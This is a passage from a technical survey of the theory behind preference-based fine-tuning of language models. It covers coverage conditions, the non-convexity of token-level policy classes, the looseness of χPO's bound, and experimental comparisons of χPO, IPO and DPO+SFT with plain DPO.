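
In a general game, unilateral coverage is weaker than covering every pair of actions. This advantage mostly disappears in preference learning, because π_ref generates the two responses independently. The coefficient is then

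C_uni = max over π, x, a and b of [π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] · [π_MW(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)].

For each prompt, the largest value of the second factor is at least 1, so C_uni is at least as large as the L∞ coefficient of every policy in the class. Unilateral coverage therefore implies all-policy coverage, which the earlier guarantees were designed not to require.

### A weaker condition: iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues show that the learner needs to cover only one rival that is nearly as strong as the best, rather than every rival. Their method, iterative χPO, extends χPO. In DPO's implicit reward, χPO replaces the logarithm of the density ratio u with φ(u) = u + log u, which adds a χ² penalty to the usual KL penalty.

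1. Fit a model ℓ̂ of the margins to the comparisons by least squares.
2. Start from π_ref. In each round, treat the estimated margin of a response against the current policy as its reward.
3. Train the next policy to maximise this reward, minus the combined χ² and KL penalty and a further penalty for moving far from the current policy. This step is a regression on pairs of unlabelled responses from π_ref.
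4. After T rounds, pick one of the T policies at random.

As in SPAC, the method can produce a mixture by choosing among the rounds at random. The opponent here is the current policy itself, and the method does not search for a worst-case preference model.

Let Π_C contain the policies whose χ²-divergence from π_ref is at most C for every prompt. Let s(C) be the margin of the strongest rival of the learned policy minus the margin of the strongest rival in Π_C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap is at most of order

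s(C) + C · log(|Π||L|/δ)/√n

for the best choice of C ≥ 1, where L is the class of margin models. (This omits a term that vanishes as the number of unlabelled pairs grows.)

An example shows how much weaker this condition can be. Suppose three common answers form a cycle and π_ref gives each of them nearly a third of the time. A fourth answer, with probability one in a million, loses to all three. C_uni is then about a million, because one possible rival always gives the fourth answer. But the strongest rival of any policy always gives one of the common answers. Its χ²-divergence is about 1, so s(C) is zero at a C of about 1. In the construction for Theorem 7.1, however, d is the only response that can beat anything under model 2, and no value of C brings it into Π_C.

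However, the condition depends on the learned policy, so one can guarantee it in advance only if every policy the method might produce has a strong, well-covered rival. According to the bound, the number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε grows like C²/ε², not C/ε² as the paper's discussion states. The policy class must also contain the exact result of the update for every current policy in Π and every margin model in L. This closure condition is like the one for SPAC, and a network of fixed size may not satisfy it.

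Huang and colleagues point out that every step is a standard supervised learning problem. But with plenty of unlabelled data, the theorem sets the number of training rounds, T, close to the number of comparisons, n, so 10,000 comparisons would require nearly 10,000 rounds.

### Explicit confidence sets

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach, applying FREEHAND's idea to preference models. The method fits a preference model by maximum likelihood and keeps every model in the class whose predictions on the data are close to the fitted model's. It then picks the policy that does best against the worst combination of a rival policy and one of those models. Each policy is penalised for its KL divergence from the initial policy, so the target is a regularised version of the minimax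 winner.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's shortfall from the equilibrium value is at most

4 · √(2 · C_pair · log(|P|/δ)/n),

where P is the class of preference models. The coefficient C_pair pairs the target policy with each possible rival, and takes the largest squared prediction error for such a pair relative to the mean squared error on the data. Like feature coverage, it counts only errors that the class allows, but for a rich class it has the same problem as unilateral concentrability. As with FREEHAND, the search for the worst case is also infeasible for neural networks.

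Ye and colleagues doubt that the coefficient is small in practice. They cite an RLHF run in which the average density ratio between the trained and initial models exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one of which would supply the data for training the other. These figures describe particular pairs of models, so they don't rule out a good policy closer to the data. But the theorem needs the data to cover the target paired with every rival, which is harder than covering the target alone. Ye and colleagues respond by collecting new labels during training.

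### When people compare whole trajectories

In robotics, a labeller typically watches two complete recordings, called trajectories, and picks the better one. The usual multi-step coefficient compares how often a policy and the data take each action in each situation at each step. Zhan and colleagues call this coefficient C_st, and write C_tr for the largest ratio of a whole trajectory's density under the policy to its density under the data.

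Density ratios multiply across steps, as they do across the tokens of a response. Suppose a robot performs a task in ten stages, and in the recorded data it does each stage either quickly or carefully with equal probability. A policy that is always careful then has C_st = 2 but C_tr = 2^10 = 1,024.

Learning can succeed even when trajectory ratios are large. If the total reward is a sum over stages, the learner only has to estimate the value of care at each stage, and the stages vary independently in random recordings. With ten stages, the linear feature-coverage coefficient is then 10.

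The real difficulty arises when the choices at different stages are linked in the recordings. In a two-stage example, the robot is quick and then careful in half of the recordings, and careful and then quick in the other half. Its situation at the second stage is the same whichever choice it made at the first. Labellers either value care, so that each careful stage earns 0.5, or value speed, so that each quick stage earns 0.5. Either way, every recording earns 0.5 in total, so labellers are equally likely to prefer either recording in a comparison. The best policy is always careful in the first case and always quick in the second, and C_st is 2 in both. But however many comparisons the learner has, its regrets in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

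Zhan and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. For any C > 1 and any horizon of at least two steps, every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times min{C − 1, 1} on some problem with C_st ≤ C, regardless of the sample size. This holds even if the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards. If the learner could observe the reward at each step, it could tell directly from the same recordings whether care or speed earns more reward.

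A second lower bound shows that worst-case regret is at least of order √((C_tr − 1)/n) for large n, so it must depend on C_tr. FREEHAND's upper bound nearly matches this rate. These results explain why APPO also requires coverage of whole trajectories.

Labels on individual actions avoid the problem. Zhan and colleagues analyse a setting in which people compare two actions in the same situation, judging each by how well things would go if every later choice were optimal. The learner fits a model to these judgements and picks the action with the highest estimated value, without any pessimism. The data must cover the situations that the optimal policy reaches and compare the actions it takes there with all the alternatives. For text, this would mean comparing good next tokens with tens of thousands of mostly senseless ones. The guarantee also assumes that near-ties with the best action are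 rare.

### Which setting describes human preference data

Labels for language models usually compare whole responses, so they are trajectory comparisons if one treats each token as a step. But the state at each token is normally all the preceding text. Covering the last step therefore means covering the whole response, so C_st is no smaller than C_tr. The lower bound rules out the more optimistic approach of measuring coverage at each position separately and ignoring the preceding text. The contextual-bandit view used so far doesn't do this, because its density ratios apply to whole responses.

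Whether human preferences form cycles is less certain. Ye and colleagues cite evidence of intransitive choices in studies of human decision-making, and argue that the problem is worse when a dataset pools the judgements of different groups. The three groups of labellers above show how pooling can produce a cycle. Ye and colleagues also note that Bradley-Terry reward models predict labels with an accuracy of only about 70%. That is weak evidence of cycles, because noisy labels would also lower accuracy. If every pair of responses differed in reward by 1, even the true reward would predict 73% of the labels.

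Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same data. The preference model was more accurate on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark, scoring 80.7% against 74.2% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 94.8% against 87.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the other three categories, the two models were within two percentage points of each other. This favours pairwise models as predictors, but it doesn't show that the preferences are cyclic, because a model that reads both answers together may simply be better at detecting which one contains a mistake.

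None of this evidence measures how often preferences over language-model responses form cycles, or how strong those cycles are. A dataset with labels from many people probably contains some cycles, so a single reward can at best approximate the preferences in it. If the cycles are weak or confined to a few prompts, a policy trained on a reward may still have a small duality gap, but the single-policy guarantees do not establish this.

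## Which assumptions hold for neural language models

Even when labels follow a reward, the guarantee for DPO+SFT requires a convex class of implicit rewards. Log-linear policies meet this condition, and theorists often use them as a stand-in for language models. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes linear rewards and the corresponding log-linear policies. But a language model generates one token at a time, which makes its class of implicit rewards non-convex even if only its last layer is trainable.

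### Why token-by-token models are not convex

A log-linear policy scores a whole response and divides by a sum over all possible responses. A language model avoids that sum by dividing by a sum over its vocabulary at every token. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts these two designs.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a simple model of this kind. Its features φ are frozen, and the probability of the next token is proportional to exp⟨θ, φ(x, y₁…y_h)⟩, where y₁…y_h are the tokens so far, including the new one. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. The log-probability of a response with H tokens is

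log π_θ(y|x) = ⟨θ, Σ_h φ(x, y₁…y_h)⟩ − Σ_h log Z_θ(x, y₁…y_{h−1}).

The first term is linear in θ, but the normalisers Z_θ are not. The normaliser for the first token depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses. Every later normaliser also depends on the tokens already chosen, so it can differ between responses. These later normalisers stay in the implicit reward and make it nonlinear in θ.

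The following two-token example, which is an original derivation and not a published result, shows the effect on convexity. The vocabulary is {A, B}, and the model has a single weight θ. It chooses A as the first token with probability σ(θ), and after an A it chooses A again with the same probability. After a B, it chooses each token with probability 1/2. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives all four responses equal probability.

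| Policy | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| θ = −2 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| Geometric average of the two | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| θ = 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A convex class of implicit rewards would contain the normalised geometric average in the third row. The average starts with A 39% of the time and then chooses each token with equal probability. Only θ = 0 gives equal probabilities after an A, but that policy starts with A half the time, so no value of θ produces the average.

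A has low probability under the average because few continuations of A are likely under both original policies, whereas the two policies are identical after B. To represent the average, a model would therefore have to predict, at each token, how much the two policies will differ over the rest of the response.

The class isn't convex because one weight controls two contexts. With a separate weight for each context, the model could represent every policy that gives all four responses some probability, and the class would be convex. A real language model can't have separate weights for each context, because the possible sequences of preceding tokens vastly outnumber its weights.

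### Whether wide networks are close enough

Large networks may behave almost linearly during fine-tuning, but that is not enough to make their policy classes convex. Fine-tuning starts from π_ref and may change each weight only slightly, and the output of a very wide network then changes almost in proportion to the change in its weights. The theory of the neural tangent kernel makes this precise. Even so, a network whose token scores are exactly linear in its weights is the frozen-feature model above, whose policy class is not convex. For the class to be nearly convex, the normalisers would have to be nearly linear too.

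They are nearly linear only close to π_ref. Let δ be the change in the weights, and let φ̄_h be the average feature of the next token under π_ref, given the preceding tokens. Then

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = ⟨δ, Σ_h (φ_h − φ̄_h)⟩ − D(x,y),

where D(x,y) adds up, over the positions in the response, the KL divergence of the new model's next-token distribution from that of π_ref. D contains all of the nonlinearity. Its average over responses from π_ref is exactly KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the implicit reward is nearly linear if this divergence is far below 1.

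Training often moves models much further. The DPO runs of Song and colleagues ended at KL divergences of 45 and 69 from the reference policy. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the change doesn't appear small. D is generally larger for responses that pass through contexts where training changed the model most. If it were the same for every response to a prompt, it would cancel, and a large D would be harmless.

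Another version of the reply is that a wide enough network can approximate almost any function, including the average of two rewards. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) limit this argument in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* by proving that networks of a fixed size compute a highly non-convex set of functions, except possibly for a few exotic activation functions. They also show that two networks can compute almost the same function even when no weights that produce the first function are close to any that produce the second. This is a further problem for confidence sets drawn around a network's weights, as the ellipsoid is for linear rewards.

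With weights stored in 16 bits, the class is finite, and a finite class with more than one reward is never exactly convex, so the practical question is how close to convex it has to be. Suppose that for every average of rewards in the class, some member of the class is within ε of that average at every response. The following steps, again an original derivation, bound the extra regret of DPO+SFT.

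1. Changing the reward by ε changes the objective F by at most 2(1 + η)ε. The reward that DPO+SFT selects is therefore at most this far from the best reward in the convex hull.
2. The objective falls short of its maximum by ηβ times a KL divergence, so the KL divergence between the learned policy and the ideal one is at most 2(1 + η)ε/(ηβ).
3. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by their KL divergence, limits the extra regret to R_max · √((1 + 1/η)ε/β).

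With 10,000 comparisons, the theorem of Liu and colleagues sets β to 0.01. If η is also 0.01 and R_max = 1, guaranteeing extra regret below 0.1 requires an ε of about one in a million. The guarantee is an upper bound on regret, so a rougher approximation may be enough in practice. A class rich enough to achieve this ε would also be very large, and the guarantee depends on the size of the class.

### What remains after dropping convexity

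χPO, the variant of DPO with a χ² penalty, has a single-policy guarantee for classes of any shape. If β suits the comparator π*, Huang and colleagues bound the regret, up to a constant, by

V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(C^{π*} · log(|Π|/δ)/n).

V_max is the largest difference between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt, under any policy in Π. This theorem needs no averages but relies on several other assumptions.

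**Realizability** requires Π to contain the optimal policy for the true reward under χPO's penalty. That policy changes with β, so tuning β changes what the network must be able to represent. If a formula turns each reward in a class into a policy in Π, the condition is equivalent to the class containing the true reward, but a fixed architecture does not guarantee that the network can represent those policies. For example, the optimal policy for a reward that favours correct Sudoku grids has to fill them in, and a network that can check a completed grid may not be able to do that.

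*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by studying DPO and similar methods as loss minimisation over a general policy class. Offline methods cannot in general reach the best policy that online RLHF could reach, so the paper measures their results against a weaker benchmark. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, this benchmark is the usual optimal KL-regularised policy.

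The **bounded implicit rewards** assumption limits the density ratio of every policy in the class to roughly V_max/β. With V_max = 2 and β = 0.1, no policy in the class can make a response more than about 18 times as likely as π_ref does. For a 200-token response, that is an average increase of only 1.5% per token.

An ordinary network class contains policies far outside this limit. If it contains a policy with a density ratio of e^25, the size that Ye and colleagues cite for one RLHF run, V_max is about 7 billion at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues note that one can remove such policies without losing the optimal one and so reduce V_max to 2R_max. Since filtering a network class may be difficult, their algorithm instead clips the differences in implicit reward in the training loss. They expect clipping to help in practice, but it leaves every policy in the class.

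**Optimisation.** χPO's theorem assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss. This is reasonable for supervised fine-tuning with frozen features, where the loss is convex in the weights, but DPO's loss is not convex. If BA beats AB in the two-token example and β = 1, the DPO loss is log(1 + 2σ(θ)). It rises from 0 to log 3 as θ increases and levels off at both ends, which a convex function cannot do unless it is constant.

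Li and colleagues prove that every stationary point of their objective is equally good, but they assume that policies are log-linear over whole responses and that the learner observes true rewards.

The proof of the error bound only requires the learned policy to fit the training labels at least as well as the target policy does, so exact optimisation is unnecessary. Because the labels are random, the target can't predict them perfectly. If every pair differs in reward by 1, for instance, its average loss is about 0.58. A large network can often reach a lower training loss by memorising labels, and so meet the requirement without finding the global minimum. The bound accounts for the risk of memorisation through the size of the policy class. This argument doesn't apply to FREEHAND, because that algorithm must find the least favourable reward for each policy.

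**Data from the reference policy.** The theorem assumes that π_ref wrote both responses in each comparison. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that if another language model wrote the responses, that model's coverage replaces the coverage of π_ref.

Changing the measure from π_ref to the data can loosen the regret bound by an amount that depends on how well the data cover π_ref. Let K be the largest ratio of a response's probability under π_ref to its probability in the data. The change multiplies every L1 coefficient by at most K, which raises the regret bound by at most a factor of √K if one retunes β. If a quarter of the responses came from π_ref, K is at most 4 and the bound at most doubles. If none did, K can be extremely large. For example, Ye and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 456 between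 two Gemma models. If the divergence from π_ref to the data were that large, K would be at least e^456.

**Bradley-Terry labels.** Cyclic preferences can make single-policy guarantees impossible, as the previous section showed. Even without cycles, the Bradley-Terry model needs a wider reward range when labellers agree more strongly. If they agree 99% of the time on some pairs, R_max must be at least 4.6. Agarwal and colleagues' bound depends on the curvature of the loss, and DPO's logistic loss has little curvature when preferences are this strong.

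### How large χPO's bound is

The size of the class and the reward range dominate the bound. The earlier count for a billion 16-bit weights gives log|Π| ≈ 1.1 × 10^10. If V_max = 2R_max, the factor V_max² · e^(4R_max) in the required number of comparisons is about 220 at R_max = 1 and 5 × 10^10 at R_max = 5.

The table gives the number of comparisons at which the bound reaches one tenth of the reward range. The comparator is best-of-16 sampling, whose L1 coefficient is about 8.3, and the calculation leaves out the theorem's unspecified constant.

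| Policy class | log(\|Π\|/δ) | Comparisons at R_max = 1 | Comparisons at R_max = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 | 10 | 2 million | 2 × 10^13 |
| Linear class with about 4,000 features | about 100,000 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Network with a billion 16-bit weights | 1.1 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^22 |

The experiments described so far used between 500 and 300,000 comparisons. With that many, the bound is many orders of magnitude too loose to be informative for a neural network, and it would be uninformative even for a short list of candidate policies.

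Part of the dependence on R_max may come from the proof, because FREEHAND's corresponding factor, κ², is about 23,000 at R_max = 5, while e^(4R_max) is about 485 million. A smaller exponent would not address the size of the class.

Counting every possible setting of the weights is also a crude way to measure the size of the policy class, because training starts from π_ref and usually stops early, so it reaches only a small part of the class. Agarwal and colleagues describe early stopping as a restriction to weights within a certain distance of the starting point. Chen and colleagues likewise call covering numbers conservative by modern standards. For next-token prediction with frozen features, they derive a bound that depends on the length of the feature vectors and on how much the features vary from one token choice to another, but not explicitly on the number of features. Most tokens are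 easy to predict from the preceding ones, so this variation may be far smaller than the length of the text suggests. A similar result for preference learning with whole networks could make the guarantee much tighter.

Even with linear rewards, a guarantee can still require a very large number of prompts. Li and colleagues prove that their learner recovers the true weights exactly if the features vary in every direction and there are enough prompts. With 4,096 features, and feature vectors and true weights of length at most 1, their condition requires about 2 × 10^14 prompts even when the features are spread as favourably as possible. They acknowledge that features often do not vary in every direction in practice, and also prove a result under a weaker coverage condition.

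The claim that a guarantee "extends to neural networks" can mean several things. χPO's theorem applies to a finite class of networks that meets its assumptions, which is an advance over DPO+SFT, but its bound isn't currently useful for predicting how a particular language model will perform. The method may still improve training, because a χ² penalty discourages large density ratios even when the bound is loose, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

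### How pretraining produces coverage

The guarantees take π_ref as given, even though its coverage determines which comparators they can reach. Chen and colleagues study how next-token prediction produces a model with good coverage in the first place. They use the coverage profile,

Cov_N(π) = the probability that a response drawn from π has π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≥ N.

They prove that best-of-N sampling with a correct scorer can come within about this much of π's success rate, and that good coverage is also necessary for it to succeed.

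A small coverage profile doesn't limit the L1 coefficient, because the rare responses above the threshold may have enormous density ratios. One way around this is to compare against a modified policy that samples from π but replaces any response whose density ratio is at least N with a draw from π_ref. This policy's density ratios are at most N + 1, and its value is at most R_max · Cov_N(π) below that of π. If Cov_100(π) = 0.01, a single-policy guarantee with a coefficient of 101 therefore applies to a policy that loses at most 1% of the reward range relative to π.

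Next-token prediction minimises cross-entropy, which amounts to minimising the KL divergence of the model from the training text. A low divergence ensures good coverage, since Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e). But the divergence can grow in proportion to response length, so this bound is weak for long responses.

Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose a response has probability 0.1% under the data distribution. A training sample of 500 responses misses it with probability 61%, and the maximum-likelihood model then gives it zero probability. This one response makes the KL divergence infinite, but the model still covers the other 99.9% of the data distribution.

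Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for maximum likelihood in general. In the frozen-feature model with d features, the coverage error falls roughly as d/n and depends only logarithmically on response length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, while coverage did not change with length. Coverage sometimes worsened while the KL divergence was still improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not always the best starting point for later training.

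These results assume that the model class contains the distribution that produced the text, and that training finds the maximum-likelihood model. If the class does not contain that distribution, the error may depend on the KL divergence of the best available model, which can be very large. If the class is convex, however, the error depends only on how well the best available model covers the text. Chen and colleagues also give a selection procedure, based on a tournament between candidate models, that achieves a similar guarantee without convexity.

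The training algorithm matters even when the loss is convex. Chen and colleagues construct a frozen-feature problem in which ordinary stochastic gradient descent, after T steps on responses of length H, still has a coverage error of order H/(T log N). Some prompts produce gradients that grow with response length and force a small step size, which slows learning on other prompts. Normalising the gradients removes this dependence on length.

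Covering the training text well is useful only if the text contains good responses. If 10% of the text's responses to a problem are correct, a coverage error of ε at N/10 can become an error of 10ε among the correct responses.

### Coverage that improves during training

An offline learner is limited to the coverage of its dataset. Kim and colleagues analyse an on-policy version of DPO that instead draws new responses from its current policy in each round, has them labelled, and trains on the resulting comparisons. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the optimal regularised policy and covers it better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

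To come within ε of the optimal policy, this method needs about C · log(1/ε) comparisons, where C is a feature-based coverage coefficient. Kim and colleagues prove that any learner restricted to responses from the initial policy needs about C/ε² in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is about 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

The first batch still has to make up for poor initial coverage. The general upper bound on C is e^(2R), where R bounds the length of the weight vector that separates the optimal policy from the initial one. This length grows as the KL penalty weakens, so C could be very large, although Kim and colleagues note that C may be much smaller than the bound. Their main theorem covers only log-linear policies, so it doesn't apply directly to models that normalise probabilities at each token. For general policy classes, they use a different definition of coverage and analyse methods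 that learn from reward differences instead of preference labels.

### Selecting responses without training a policy

A developer can also leave π_ref unchanged and use a reward model to choose among its responses. This trains no policy, so it doesn't require a policy class that is convex or contains the optimal policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this approach for a given reward model r̂ whose root-mean-square error on responses from π_ref is ε.

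Coverage remains essential because, for any selection method and any coefficient C of at least 16 that π_ref allows, there is a problem on which the method's regret is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). Best-of-N sampling does not always achieve this square-root rate. A larger N makes a good response more likely to appear, but also makes the reward model more likely to overrate a bad one. With the best choice of N, the regret is of order (C · ε²)^(1/3), ignoring the reward range and logarithms. Best-of-N achieves the square-root rate, up to a logarithm, if the L∞ coefficient replaces the L1 coefficient.

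Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the χ² penalty while selecting a response:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score each with r̂.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max{(r̂ − λ)/β, 0} over these responses equals 1.
3. Draw new responses and accept each with a probability proportional to max{(r̂ − λ)/β, 0}. Return the first one accepted.

With a suitable β, the regret is of order √(C · ε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. For C = 8, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, this is about 0.03, ignoring constants, compared with 0.15 for best-of-N. The method needs a few hundred samples per prompt. Applying a KL penalty in the same way would take many more, because at β = 0.1 its density ratios can reach about e^(R_max/β) ≈ 22,000, compared with about R_max/β = 10 for this method. Unlike with best-of-N, drawing more samples at a fixed β cannot push the regret above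 the guaranteed bound.

To find how large ε is, one can measure the error of a fixed reward model directly. A bound based on the size of the reward class would be as uninformative as χPO's bound. Suppose two labellers independently judge each comparison in a new set. Let p̂ be the predicted probability that the first response wins, and let y₁ and y₂ be the two labels, equal to 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. The average of (p̂ − y₁)(p̂ − y₂) estimates the mean squared error of p̂, because the noise in the two labels is independent.

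With a million pairs, the standard error of this estimate is at most 0.001, no matter how many weights the reward model has. Converting it into an error in reward differences can multiply it by up to 26 at R_max = 1 and up to 23,000 at R_max = 5. The check therefore avoids the problem of class size, but it gives a useful guarantee only if the range of rewards is small.

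## What experiments with language models show

The error bounds for χPO and DPO+SFT are too loose to predict how well a language model will perform, but researchers have compared models trained with each method to models trained with plain DPO. Both methods did about as well as DPO or better in nearly all of these tests, though it is much less clear that pessimism is the reason.

### χPO on summarisation

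Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-1b, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and trained it with each method on about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the summaries in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's summaries that GPT-4o preferred, with the standard error over three random seeds.

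| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

Huang and colleagues treat one pass over the data at β = 0.05 as the standard setup for DPO, and DPO and χPO perform equally well there. χPO does better when training is longer or the penalty is weaker. When they tracked quality over two passes, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO improved smoothly and levelled off.

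The results therefore show that χPO tolerates bad settings. They don't show that it produces a better model, because its best win rate is 0.7 points above DPO's best and the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points. The tolerance is still useful because DPO's training loss is a poor indicator of falling quality, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found.

Huang and colleagues also ran a different version of χPO from the one in their theorem. Large density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so they replaced φ(u) = u + log u with u^α + γ log u and limited the range of the first term. With α = 1, this is the combined χ² and KL penalty. With α = 1/4, the penalty is weaker and the single-policy guarantee holds only at a slower rate. They chose α and γ by a small grid search, which was extra tuning that DPO did not get. Based on their list of settings, only the two-pass run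 at β = 0.05 seems to have used the full χ² penalty.

### How much of the gain is stronger regularisation

At equal β, χPO stayed much closer to π_ref than DPO did, as measured by KL divergence on two of the seeds. So the same β means a stronger penalty under χPO, and DPO with a larger β might have done just as well. Huang and colleagues report no DPO runs with β above 0.05.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests which values of β are comparable across the two methods. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than another, and the worse response has a density ratio of 1. Under DPO's optimal policy, the better response then has a density ratio of e^(1/β). Under the modified χPO, its ratio u solves u^α + γ log u = 1 + 1/β. The last column below gives the β at which DPO would reach the same ratio.

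| χPO run | α | γ | Density ratio u | Matching β for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05, one pass | 1/4 | 1 | 16,000 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.05, two passes | 1 | 1 | 18 | 0.35 |
| β = 0.05, four passes | 1/4 | 0.1 | 150,000 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.005, all runs | 1/4 | 0.1 | 1.6 billion | 0.05 |

The χPO runs at β = 0.05 have no matching DPO runs, so stronger regularisation could explain most of χPO's advantage there. The χPO runs at β = 0.005 do match the DPO runs at β = 0.05. DPO is ahead after one pass, 55.8% to 50.6%, but χPO is ahead after four, 51.6% to 38.0%. A stronger overall penalty would not easily explain χPO's lead after four passes.

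The match is exact only for a reward lead of 1, though. For a lead of 0.1, χPO at β = 0.005 allows a density ratio of about 150,000, while DPO at β = 0.05 allows about 7. For a lead of 3, χPO allows roughly e^26 and DPO roughly e^60. χPO is therefore looser than DPO for small leads and stricter for large ones, as a penalty on large density ratios should be. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimal policy, which one pass over the data may not achieve.

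A more direct check would plot quality against KL divergence for many settings of each method. *ConfPO* (2025) includes such plots for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compare its method, which learns from fewer than half of the tokens in each response, with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy. ConfPO's curve is higher on both models, so its advantage doesn't come only from staying closer to the starting model. The same plot for χPO and DPO would show whether χPO produces better summaries at a given KL divergence from π_ref.

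### Preventing the collapse without pessimism

Changing the loss is another possible remedy for DPO's decline with longer training. DPO uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−βz)), where z is the log density ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. IPO uses the squared loss (βz − 1)² instead. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR with each loss at β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare its summaries with those of the starting model.

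Summary quality improved at a similar rate with both losses early in training. With the logistic loss, it peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its peak.

The logistic loss always falls when z rises, so training keeps increasing z. The squared loss has a target, z = 1/β, and penalises overshooting it. By the end of training, the average z was about 73 with the logistic loss (DPO) and 4.7 with the squared loss (IPO). A z of 73 means the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of nearly 10^32. Both losses lowered the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, but the drop was mild with the squared loss and drastic with the logistic loss.

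Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this difference from the curvature of the losses. Their regret bound contains a term of order √(C · ε/c), where C measures coverage, ε is how far the learned policy's loss is above the minimum, and c is the curvature of the loss. At the end of training, they measured a curvature of 0.00066 for DPO's logistic loss, compared with 2.0 for the squared loss. If C and ε are equal, the term is about 55 times as large for DPO as for the squared loss.

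The squared loss isn't pessimistic, however. In the earlier example with three responses and one comparison, it would fix the ratio of π(a) to π(b) but put no limit on π(c). Its stability therefore suggests that DPO's collapse comes partly from how the logistic loss treats responses in the dataset, and not only from responses the data don't cover.

χPO could owe some of its robustness to the same thing. With α = γ = 1, the gradient on a response's log-probability is proportional to 1 + u, where u is its density ratio. A preferred response that has become likelier gets a larger push than a rejected one that has become rarer, whereas DPO pushes both equally hard. Comparing χPO with IPO on the same data would help to separate this effect from pessimism about unseen responses.

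Agarwal and colleagues also tried removing π_ref from the loss. With the squared loss, the summaries became slightly but consistently worse. With the logistic loss, removing it barely changed how the summaries compared with the starting model's.

### DPO+SFT on chat, mathematics and coding

Liu and colleagues tested DPO+SFT on two models with about 7 billion parameters, using the preferred responses as the baseline for the SFT term. They trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, for one pass at β = 0.01. They trained a Gemma model on a smaller mixture of datasets for two passes at β = 0.05. They ran DPO with the same settings in each case, and the paper lists a single random seed.

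| Test | Mistral, DPO+SFT | Mistral, DPO | Gemma, DPO+SFT | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the other method (GPT-4 judge) | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 21.0% | 17.3% | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

DPO+SFT does better than plain DPO in every row, but by small margins. The direct comparisons in the first row use only 150 prompts, so their standard error is about 4 points and neither result is clearly different from a tie. Adjusting for length cuts the Mistral model's lead on AlpacaEval from 3.7 points to 2.1, so some of that lead came from longer answers. Plain DPO accounts for most of the improvement over the starting models. On the length-adjusted test, it raised the Mistral model's win rate from 7.2% to 21.2%, and adding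 the SFT term raised it by another 2.1 points.

Mathematics and coding tests don't need a judge, because the answers are right or wrong. For these tests, Liu and colleagues retrained the Gemma model at β = 0.5 with a variant of the method that gives the SFT term a weight of 0.2 and divides it by the length of the response, so that long responses don't dominate the term.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | DPO+SFT |
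|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC Challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
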